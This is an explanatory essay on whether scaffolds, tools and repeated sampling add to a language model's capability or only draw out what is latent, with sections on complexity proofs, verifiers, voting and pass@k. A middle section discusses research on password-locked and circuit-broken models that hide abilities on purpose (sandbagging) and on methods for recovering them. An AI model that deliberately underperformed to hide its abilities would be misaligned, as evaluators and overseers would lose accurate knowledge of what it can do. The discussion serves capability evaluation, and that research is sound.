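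Brown said in 2025 that the ideal harness is no harness, but he was happy to give a chess-playing model a tool for checking whether a move is legal, provided that the model chose when to use it. He objected mainly to programs that do the model's thinking for it. If "scaffold" also covers tools and data, models would still have a scaffold even if he is right about those programs. Permissions and logs seldom raise a benchmark score, but access to tools and fresh information can raise it a great deal. Much of the case that a model can do more with a scaffold than alone rests on that access.

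## The view that a model with a scaffold can do more than the model

Some researchers attribute ability to the model and scaffold together. They accept that the weights fix how likely the model is to give any reply to any text in a single call. But a scaffold can make thousands of calls, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones, and the chain may solve problems that no single call can. Similarly, a computer's processor only carries out simple instructions on small pieces of data, but with memory and a program it can do far more than any one instruction does.

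On this view, a scaffold lets a model do more because it can store results and call the model again, check each step before the next one builds on it, and bring in information that the weights do not contain.

### Stored state and repeated calls

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, applied the comparison with a processor to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text per call, one that replies without randomness is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot reliably tell whether a very long string of brackets is properly nested, because it runs out of states to keep track of the open ones.

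To get around this limit, Schuurmans added a memory of named values and a short loop. Each cycle takes the next prompt from memory, inserts stored values into it, calls the model and saves whatever values the reply assigns. Fifteen prompts, with no change to the weights, were enough to make the model carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, a very simple machine that can run any algorithm if it has enough memory and time.

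*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the code around the model did some of the computing. It shows that a model can simulate a universal Turing machine alone if it can write an unlimited chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules that the simulation needs. The model's own output serves as the memory, so the memory doesn't have to come from a scaffold.

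In practice, models make mistakes when they keep track of a long computation in their own text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this in *The Deterministic Horizon*, using puzzles that ask for a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across the twelve models tested, each solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles when reasoning in text, and between 76% and 94% when reasoning with tools.

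Training on ideal solutions raised the score by only 0.9 points, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the models' architecture limits them. The cause is less certain than that, because the one mechanism they directly measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They expect no such decline on tasks like summarizing, where many answers are acceptable. An ordinary search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second, so the tools probably did the hardest part of solving them.

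### Searching a graph

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) give the most precise argument about repeated calls in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They wanted to explain why very simple loops help models that are already strong, including systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their example task is to decide whether a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, contains a route from a start point to a target.

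The model in their example answers only one kind of question, whether a link runs from one given point to another. It finds the answer by looking it up in a table of links. The scaffold runs a breadth-first search:

1. It marks the start as reached.
2. It asks the model about links from the points reached in the last round to every point not yet reached.
3. It marks the points that those links lead to.
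4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a round reaches nothing new, and answers yes if it has marked the target.

The scaffold never queries the same link twice, so a graph with N points needs at most N² calls. For 1,000 points, that is a million calls at most, and the scaffold needs to store only about 3,000 bits and a few counters.

Gai and colleagues then ask whether a model could read the whole table and answer the route question in a single pass. Their proof uses two classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them:

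- TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, within limits, and its gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on. It can do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.
- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with a tiny working memory, enough to hold a few positions in the input, if it may guess and needs only one series of guesses to succeed. The route question belongs here, since the machine can remember its current point, guess the next link and carry on.

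Language models are usually transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can compute anything that one pass through a transformer can. Very simple circuits can translate every other NL problem into the route question, so if one pass could answer every route question, TC<sup>0</sup> would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe it does not, although nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can match the scaffold on all graphs in a single pass.

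A chain of thought does not help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, because there are then few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all in parallel with just two more layers. Gai and colleagues also cite a result by Mirtaheri and colleagues that, if another standard conjecture holds, one long chain of thought can solve a similar problem that a majority vote over many short ones cannot.

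The proof gives little indication of how a particular model will score on a benchmark. It concerns graphs of every size, with no upper limit, so a given model may still answer most route questions, or all those below a certain size. It also doesn't cover the long chains of thought that current reasoning models write, in which a model may be able to carry out the search itself. In the proof, the model only does a table lookup that a line of ordinary code could do. A defender of the elicitation argument can therefore agree that the system is more powerful than the model and still credit the difference to whoever wrote the search.

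### Training a model to replace its scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could move a scaffold's benefit into the weights. They recorded a model working inside a scaffold (the teacher) and trained another model (the student) to produce the same records without the scaffold.

The first experiments trained tiny transformers, with about 0.68 million weights, to write strings of 64 properly nested brackets or to solve Sokoban puzzles, which involve pushing a box through a small maze. One scaffold undid steps that made success less likely according to a verifier. Another searched through possible positions, using the model to choose which moves to try. Student models of the same size, trained on records from the models with scaffolds, never matched them. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a scaffold, and those that started from the original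 model scored about the same as it did. Training on twenty times as many records barely changed these results.

The same gap appeared with Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on competition mathematics. The scaffold was a tree of calls. In the largest tree, 64 calls each attempted the problem, and 21 more combined the attempts in stages into one solution. The teacher reached 43.6% with these 85 calls, compared with about 31% for one ordinary attempt. The student, which had to write everything in one pass, levelled off near 36%. It recovered most of the gain from small trees but not from large ones.

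Some changes narrowed or closed the gap:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger student | On competition mathematics, a student with 4 billion weights beat the teacher. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students also beat theirs. With the other search method, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 but never closed. |
| A simpler scaffold | When the scaffold only deleted the last four tokens after a mistake, a same-size student wrote 97.0% of bracket strings correctly, against 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. When the mix of brackets changed, the best student got 68% and the teacher 87%. |
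| A longer chain of thought | On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well alone as with the scaffold. |

Adjusting more of the weights in Qwen3-1.7B gained only about two points, so the size of the model seems to have mattered more than the training method. But a model with 4 billion weights may know more mathematics than one with 1.7 billion. The teacher also used 85 calls and the student only one, so some of the teacher's advantage may come from the extra computation rather than from how the tree combined the answers.

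A scaffold can also work through more text than the model can read at once. On QED-Nano, a small model built for writing proofs, a tree of 40 calls gave a clear gain, but trees of five to seven calls did not. The larger tree's record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window of 262,000 tokens. Gai and colleagues could not have trained a student model on complete records of that length.

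### Checking each step

A calculation illustrates the second source of added power. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. An attempt then succeeds with probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. At 20 calls per attempt, a success takes about 21 million calls.

Now suppose a perfect checker examines each step as soon as the model produces it, and the scaffold has the model retry any wrong step until it is right. Each step takes two tries on average, so the task takes about 40 calls. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, that the expected number of calls for D steps is 2<sup>D</sup>·D without step checks and 2D with them.

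The model is equally good at each step in both cases. But someone who gave it 128 unchecked attempts would see a success in only about one of every 8,000 such tests, and would probably conclude that the model can't do the task. A cleverer scaffold can't always make up for the missing checker. Botta and colleagues construct a 20-step task on which any method without step checks needs at least 524,288 calls on average, because the model's last step gives useful information only after one secret sequence of earlier steps.

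The calculation assumes a checker that detects whether a partial answer can still be completed correctly, which can be as hard as solving the task. One example from Botta and colleagues is the task of picking numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. Adding the numbers is enough to check a complete answer, but nobody knows a fast general method for telling whether a partial selection can still be completed. For many tasks, therefore, most of the difficulty moves from the model to the checker.

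Real checkers miss faults, too. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a scaffold that runs scientific computer simulations and checks each step before starting the next. Over 18 runs, the agent made 134 repairs, 117 of them because a step failed its own check. Another eight faults passed their own step's check and were found only later, and both of the failed runs had at least one of these faults. Stricter checks would not have caught all eight, because some were conflicts between steps that each looked correct alone.

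Many agents also ignore evidence that they already have. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Current scaffolds are therefore far from the perfect checker in the calculation, but a scaffold that only made agents use evidence already in their records might prevent many failures.

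### A million steps without an error

The largest demonstration of step-by-step correction uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Models that have to write out all the moves themselves usually succeed with up to five or six disks and fail almost every time with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, inside a scaffold called MAKER.

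MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. The call receives a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The rest of the history is left out, so a long text cannot cause the model to lose track. The scaffold samples several replies for each move and accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

If each reply is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong replies agree, the vote picks the right answer with probability

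1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong. Without voting, its chance of making more than a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of error falls to about one in a billion per move, and the system solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs little more computation per step. Assigning several moves to each call would require much more computation, because the expected amount rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

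The scaffold also discarded badly formatted replies and any longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. With a three-vote lead and these rules, MAKER made every move correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting works only if the model makes different mistakes on different tries. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both, but a few moves in the full puzzle had unusually high error rates. In the model from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a majority vote still errs about 8% of the time, however many agents vote, if each agent errs 16% of the time and the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5.

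The puzzle also suited this approach unusually well, because every prompt contained the strategy, the scaffold fixed in advance what counted as a step, and a short computer program could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can carry out instructions without error, separately from whether it can come up with a plan. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that also decides how to split up the task. It is still unknown whether most useful work can be broken into steps this small.

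A defender of the elicitation argument can say that GPT-4.1-mini already knew how to make each move and that the scaffold only made it reliable. Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as solving a problem that a single agent cannot solve. The two sides agree about what happened at each step but disagree about whether reliability across a million steps is an ability in its own right.

### Information from outside

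Better search and better checking cannot give a model information that is in neither its weights nor its prompt. Qwen3-8B, for instance, could name the producer of *Blow Out* only after the scaffold retrieved the right page.

*T1* (2025) proves a version of this point for a model that checks whether a + b = c. To be almost always right without a calculator, the model must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows with the cube of the problem's size, whereas with a calculator it needs to store none. This bound depends on the theorem's assumptions about learning, and it applies better to unrelated facts than to addition, which follows a short rule.

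It is often hard to tell whether a tool adds information or only helps the model use what it already has. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes a test for this in models that answer questions about images. Such models often shrink an image before processing it, which removes detail. For questions that the model gets right only with an image tool, the test reruns the tool on the shrunken image. If the tool still helps, the shrunken image contained the necessary detail and the model had failed to use it. Otherwise, the tool had supplied information that the model never received.

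This distinction helps predict which gains will last. Training can in principle teach a model to do the first kind of work itself, and some of this happened by accident in *Tool-to-Self*. When the model learned with the tool available, the tool's advantage peaked at 6.4 points and then fell to 3.6 while the overall score kept rising. Such training cannot recover detail that the model discards before it starts, or supply today's news.

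### Scaling the system

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, draws a practical conclusion from the system view, that researchers should improve the scaffold as deliberately as they improve models. Gu writes the performance of an agent over a long task as

P<sub>H</sub> = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G),

where R is the model's reasoning, M is memory, C is the choice of what goes into each call, S is the choice of skills and tools, O is the control loop, and G is verification and permissions. Larger and better-trained models improve R, and engineers can improve the other five while the weights stay fixed. The formula is only a way to organize the parts. Gu gives no rule for computing Φ and accepts that the factors overlap, since a stronger model can make up for a badly chosen context.

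Gu's main claim is that once models are capable enough, further gains on long tasks depend increasingly on the other five parts. The condition matters because a weak model may fail at the individual steps, and even a perfect control loop would not fix that. Gu does not say how capable is enough, which makes the claim hard to test.

Gu cites an internal Anthropic test in which a team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 directing copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But in Anthropic's related analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A team of agents uses more tokens, so much of its lead may come from the extra tokens. Gu also cites SWE-agent, whose redesigned tools substantially raised a fixed model's score on real bug reports. That is stronger evidence that scaffolds help, although Liu and Han found only small differences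 between most finished coding products.

More scaffolding can also do harm. Gu gives the example of a stored note that records which file contains a piece of code. After someone reorganizes the project, the note is wrong, but its text hasn't changed and the scaffold keeps retrieving it, so the agent may confidently change the wrong thing. Gu recommends treating each memory as a hypothesis and checking it against the current files before acting on it.

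Gu argues that stronger models won't make this work unnecessary because, much as McAteer says, something outside the model must still control what an agent may do. Gu gives the same answer to the idea that companies will train the whole agent as one piece. This is a good reason to keep a scaffold, but it gives little reason to expect the scaffold to solve harder problems.

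## When a capability counts as already present in a model

A supporter of the elicitation argument and someone who credits the whole system can agree on every number from the *Blow Out* experiment and still disagree about whether Qwen3-8B was already able to answer the question. Part of the dispute is about what "already able" means. Researchers use at least five definitions, under which a frozen model has a capability if:

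1. some prompt makes it do the task;
2. it gives the correct answer with a probability above zero;
3. it gives the correct answer within a stated number of attempts;
4. a small amount of further training makes it do the task;
5. it would do the task if it tried.

Latent capability means something different under each of them.

### One question under five definitions

Some prompt makes Qwen3-8B name George Litto, because the improved scaffold usually got it to do so by retrieving the page on him. A prompt that stated who produced the film would also work. The "some prompt" definition treats these two cases alike, although the model has to find the name in a page of text in the first case and only has to copy it in the second.

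A probability above zero of giving the correct answer is too weak a test of whether a model has a capability. A model assigns some chance to every token, so it will eventually produce almost any name if someone samples for long enough. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. But so can a program that draws words at random, and that program doesn't know who produced a particular film. The paper therefore uses a stricter term, "controllable", for a model that a user can steer to a chosen meaning almost every time. It adds that whether a model is controllable becomes a non-trivial question once the user's time is limited, for instance to a prompt engineer's working day.

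Limiting the number of attempts gives a clearer answer, but the answer depends on the scaffold. Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts under the base scaffold and usually succeeded on the first attempt under the improved one. Even 128 failures do not prove that success is impossible, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row about 28% of the time, yet would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds for the chance that a model solves a task. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible within the computing budget. Above the upper one, which someone still has to choose, the model solves the task reliably. Between them, the model sometimes solves the task, but a success may be only a lucky guess.

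The fine-tuning definition needs more care. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Training Qwen3-8B on the *Blow Out* question itself would add the fact to the weights, so a correct answer afterwards would not show whether the fact was there before. A fairer test would train the model on other questions until it learned to use the result of one search in the next. If a handful of examples were enough, the model was probably close to having that skill already, whereas if it took a hundred thousand, the training probably taught the skill. There is no agreed point at which revealing an ability becomes teaching it. Since fine-tuning also changes the weights, success is only indirect evidence about the original model.

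The last definition comes from philosophers, who have long analysed human abilities by asking whether a person would succeed if they tried. Some have adapted this idea to language models without assuming that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the task best explains the output. One can test this by changing the input. If the model is trying to name a film's producer, its answer should change when the question names a different film but not when the question is only reworded. The model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of prompts, tools and sampling settings.

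This test excludes a prompt that tells the model to answer "George Litto" to everything, because the answer would not change with the film, but it does not exclude a scaffold that retrieves the Litto page. With that page in front of it, Qwen3-8B can pick out the producer, and would presumably pick out a different one from a page on another film. So it can find a producer's name in a text. Whether it can also answer the original question depends on whether the search counts as part of the model's work or as part of the test conditions. On the philosophical account, this is largely a matter of convention, and a sufficiently elaborate scaffold may be better described as making a new model.

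### Why "some prompt exists" is too easy

Under the elicitation argument, a model gets credit only for good replies to texts that do not contain the solution. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar condition. It defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it does a task well across representative inputs, and as possessing the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

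Many prompts fall between these two. A prompt might list common French word endings with their English equivalents, or explain step by step how to guess a word's meaning from its Latin root. Such a prompt contains some of the skill but no translations.

A mathematical result shows how much this matters. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every function that any computer program can compute, if it gets the right prompt for each function. In other words, prompting is Turing complete. Their proof works as follows:

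1. Write the desired function as a program for a very simple machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. The machine can only move along a tape, write a zero or a one, jump to another instruction depending on what it reads, and halt.
2. Put this program into the prompt, followed by the input.
3. Have the transformer carry out the program one step at a time and write each step into its chain of thought. From this record it can work out what is on the tapes at any point.
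4. Read the answer off the end of the chain with a simple routine.

The prompt contains the method for computing a function. It cannot list all the answers, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many possible inputs. The transformer cannot have memorized all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has a finite number of weights. If the rule against giving away the solution forbids only answers, this one transformer already has every ability a computer can have, from playing chess to calculating taxes. If the rule also forbids methods, it excludes much ordinary prompting, such as telling a model to check its arithmetic in a certain way.

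Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer for the proof. They assumed that it does arithmetic exactly and can write as long a chain of thought as the program requires. But real models lose track of long computations, as Guo and colleagues found with puzzles. An evaluator therefore cannot use the theorem to determine what a particular commercial model can do with a clever prompt.

Similar results cover more ordinary models, though, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even an untrained model with random weights can carry out universal computation by generating text. Since an untrained model passes this test, passing it cannot show what training has put into a model. The paper itself concludes that when models fail at planning or logic, it cannot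 be because they are inherently unable to carry out the computation.

Experiments also show that a prompt can make real models produce very unlikely text. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b on passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, an optimizer searched for a short string that would make the model continue with a chosen token. It found such strings for some of the tokens that were least likely without them. A low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that no prompt would work. But these searches also started from the desired output, so their success shows that someone who knows the answer can get the model to repeat it.

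One practical rule is that whoever writes the prompt should finish it before seeing the test tasks, as in scaffold searches that measure their results on held-out tasks. The prompt then cannot contain the answers, except by luck or because the tasks repeat. It can still contain a method, and there is no equally simple rule for that. The best one can do is report what method the prompt contained and who supplied it.

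### What prompts cannot do and weight changes can

There are also theoretical reasons to think that prompts have limits. Prefix-tuning leaves a model's weights alone and uses training to choose vectors that go in front of the text. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so prefix-tuning can do more than a written prompt. But Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that it is still less expressive than fine-tuning all the weights.

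The reason lies in how a transformer reads. In each layer, the model computes how much each token should draw on every token before it. If s<sub>j</sub> is the score of token j, its share of the attention is

a<sub>j</sub> = exp(s<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(s<sub>k</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the tokens available. A prefix adds terms to the sum and so reduces every other share by the same factor. Suppose that a token gives 40% of its attention to one word and 20% to another. A prefix that takes half of the attention cuts these to 20% and 10%, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, and could reverse the ratio.

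Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes cannot teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns. Their argument holds strictly only for a layer whose input is otherwise the same. In a deep model, the prefix changes the first layer's output, so the ratios between attention weights in later layers can shift. It is hard to say how much this loosens the limit in a large model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit, starting with a single-layer transformer. It constructs a dataset of two examples that share a token and shows that no tuned prompt can make the model fit both.

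*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt to infer which of the kinds of task it met in training it is now facing. An idealized example shows why this limits what a prompt can do. Suppose a model has seen flips of only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt with many heads, it predicts heads with a probability close to 80%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, it considers both coins equally likely and predicts 50%, but if the next flip is a head, its prediction jumps to 68%. No prompt makes it treat the coin as fair from then on, because its training included no fair coins, but training on fair coins would.

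These limits are compatible with Turing completeness. Qiu and colleagues built a transformer that can follow any program, and they let it write as much as it needed. Petrov and colleagues studied what adding a prefix to the text can change when the weights are already given. The limits on a frozen model therefore depend partly on how much it may write.

If fine-tuning can produce behaviour that no prompt can, a model may have a capability under the fine-tuning definition but not under the prompt-based one. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their own prompt-based definition covers what somebody could exploit through a company's interface, but not what somebody with access to the weights could bring out by fine-tuning. An evaluator worried about stolen weights therefore needs the fine-tuning definition, while the prompt-based one is enough for a company that only wants to know what a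 better scaffold might achieve.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which abilities remain hidden in an ordinary model, so it is hard to tell whether a method for bringing them out has missed something. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities themselves, training a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, the locked model was a version of DeepSeek with seven billion weights, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. The password was an innocuous sentence at the start and end of the prompt. To stop other odd sentences from unlocking the model, they put a wrong password into 80% of the examples that taught it to answer badly.

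They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The four main tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 programs whose bugs the model had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

| What the researchers used | What they recovered |
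|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | One example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers. MMLU needed a few hundred. Explanations of faults never reached the score with the password. |
| Fine-tuning on good answers from one subject only | Usually as much as with examples from all subjects, even when each subject had its own password |
| Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model | More than Llama 7B's own score, but often far less than the score with the password |
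| Reinforcement learning, with a check of each answer but no good examples | Most of the ability on programming and explaining faults, much less on mathematics |

One of the reinforcement learning methods had the locked model answer 640 problems, kept the 64 best answers, trained the model on them and repeated this up to 50 times. This method needs some correct answers to begin with. On mathematics, the locked model had learned to imitate a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

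These results partly support the fine-tuning definition. One good example can hardly teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. But the locked models were probably easier to unlock than a natural case would be. They only had to follow a simple rule about a password, and they had recently practised the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a separate experiment with very small models that learned the rule from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers also raised scores slightly, so a small part of the recovery may have come from disturbing the lock rather than from the good answers.

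Greenblatt and colleagues also said that their models test for abilities that a prompt could reach, not for gains from tools or agent scaffolds. Their methods changed the weights, which the builder of a scaffold cannot do. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested how much hidden ability methods such as prompting can recover. They used password-locked models and a sturdier kind made by circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of the task when the password is missing. Prompting could recover hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but in the sturdier models only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code.

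Later work complicates this result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models with both kinds of lock. In the table, "base" is the model before it was trained to follow instructions, and "instruct" is the model after. The figures are percent accuracy, averaged over five trials for fine-tuning.

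| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning through a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

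Here, prompting beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, the reverse of what one might expect from Greenblatt and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning was also unreliable. In several cases, results for the same method and model varied by more than ten points between trials. With the circuit-broken base model, five solved examples gave 26.8%, while starting the answer for the model gave 60.8%. Neither method changed the weights, but an evaluator who tried only the solved examples would have concluded that the knowledge was missing.

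A method that works on the model's internal signals may do as well as fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that its method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The method closed 94% and 99% of the gap between scores with and without the password on the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a Gemma model. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

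Hidden abilities in ordinary models are harder to interpret. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested whether models ask for missing information when a user's request is vague. Qwen3.5-27B did so for 1.6% of requests whose purpose was unclear, and a prompt encouraging it to ask raised this to 38.4%. The paper takes this as proof that the ability was already in the weights, "suppressed rather than absent". But the prompted model was no more efficient at getting useful information from its questions, and it also asked questions about 42.8% of requests that were already complete. Further training brought much better results. The prompt made the model ask more often, but did little to help it ask good questions at the right time. These results come from a single prompt, and a better one might have done more.

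### What a usable claim has to state

Whether a model "has" a capability depends on the scaffold, the budget and the outside information allowed. People often leave these conditions out, but stating them makes a capability claim testable.

A claim that a model has a capability should specify the scaffold, the budget and the outside information used. The scaffold includes the wording of the prompt and the method of drawing out the answer. The circuit-broken Mistral model scored from 26.8% to 60.8% depending on these. The claim should also say whether the people who built the scaffold had seen the test tasks. The budget covers the number of attempts, the computation allowed in each, and how the correct attempt is picked out if there are several, which pass@k leaves out. The outside information includes retrieved pages, solved examples, written methods and any rules in code that do part of the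 task.

A claim that a model has a capability should also cover a group of tasks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from random variation, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misread the answer. A single success can mislead too. The *Blow Out* question is a good illustration, but one question cannot show how well Qwen3-8B answers questions that need two searches.

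A complete claim about that one question would be that, with access to Wikipedia, two searches and at most four model calls per attempt, Qwen3-8B failed to name the producer in any of 128 attempts under the base scaffold and succeeded in 122 of 128 under a scaffold that Claude Opus 5 wrote. People on both sides could accept this claim and still disagree about how much credit Opus 5 deserves, which no further test of Qwen3-8B would settle.

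Claims that a model lacks a capability need more caution. As Greenblatt and colleagues note, an undiscovered prompt may always do better, so a test can show only that certain methods failed within a certain budget. How much a negative result means depends on whether a larger budget would have changed it. If enough attempts with a simple scaffold would solve everything that a better scaffold solves, then 128 failures mostly show that the test included too few attempts.

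## Whether repeated sampling sets an upper limit

Suppose a scaffold sends a model the same prompt k times and returns one of the k answers. It might choose by taking a vote, running unit tests or asking another model. If all k answers are wrong, the scaffold returns a wrong answer, however well it chooses. Its success rate therefore cannot exceed pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k answers is right.

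Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given task. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Some tasks are harder than others, so p varies across a benchmark. The figure for the whole benchmark is

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>],

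where E means the average over tasks. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is the most that a scaffold can gain by choosing better among k answers to one prompt.

### Five tasks

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, which a model solves with probability 0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0 on each attempt. The table gives pass@k for this benchmark and for two versions in which a better scaffold has raised the probability of solving one task.

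| Success rates | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five tasks | 12.2% | 35.1% | 54.6% | 72.6% |
| Third task raised from 0.01 to 0.5 | 22.0% | 53.2% | 61.9% | 72.6% |
| Last task raised from 0 to 0.05 | 13.2% | 43.1% | 74.5% | 92.6% |

The score on the original benchmark can't exceed 80%, because the model never solves the last task, however many attempts it gets. Raising the per-attempt success rate on the third task to 0.5 adds 9.8 points at k = 1 but less than a thousandth of a point at k = 1,000, because a thousand attempts almost always solved that task already. Raising the rate on the last task to 0.05 adds only 1 point at k = 1 but 20 points at k = 1,000, and it raises the upper limit from 80% to 100%.

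Researchers call a change elicitation when it makes the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, and expansion when it lets the model solve tasks that were out of reach within the attempt budget. With a budget of ten attempts (k = 10), improving the third task adds 18 points and improving the last task adds only 8. Somebody who stopped at ten attempts would wrongly conclude that the change to the third task had done more to widen the model's reach, although the model could already solve that task.

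Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula for a single task is also a mistake. The five tasks average 12.2%, which would predict a pass@10 of 72.8%, more than twice the true figure. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this shortcut always overstates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty, and that the error grows as the difficulties spread further apart.

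### How coverage grows with more attempts

The best-known measurements of repeated sampling come from *Large Language Monkeys*, by Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, and up to 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports whose fixes touch a single file. The models are now old, but the results have shaped the debate since.

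Using an open-source agent scaffold, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best published system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Weak models sometimes gained even more. With 10,000 attempts, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

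Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and all of them scored zero, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Repeated sampling did reach something like an upper limit here, although 10,000 failures on a problem are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.03%.

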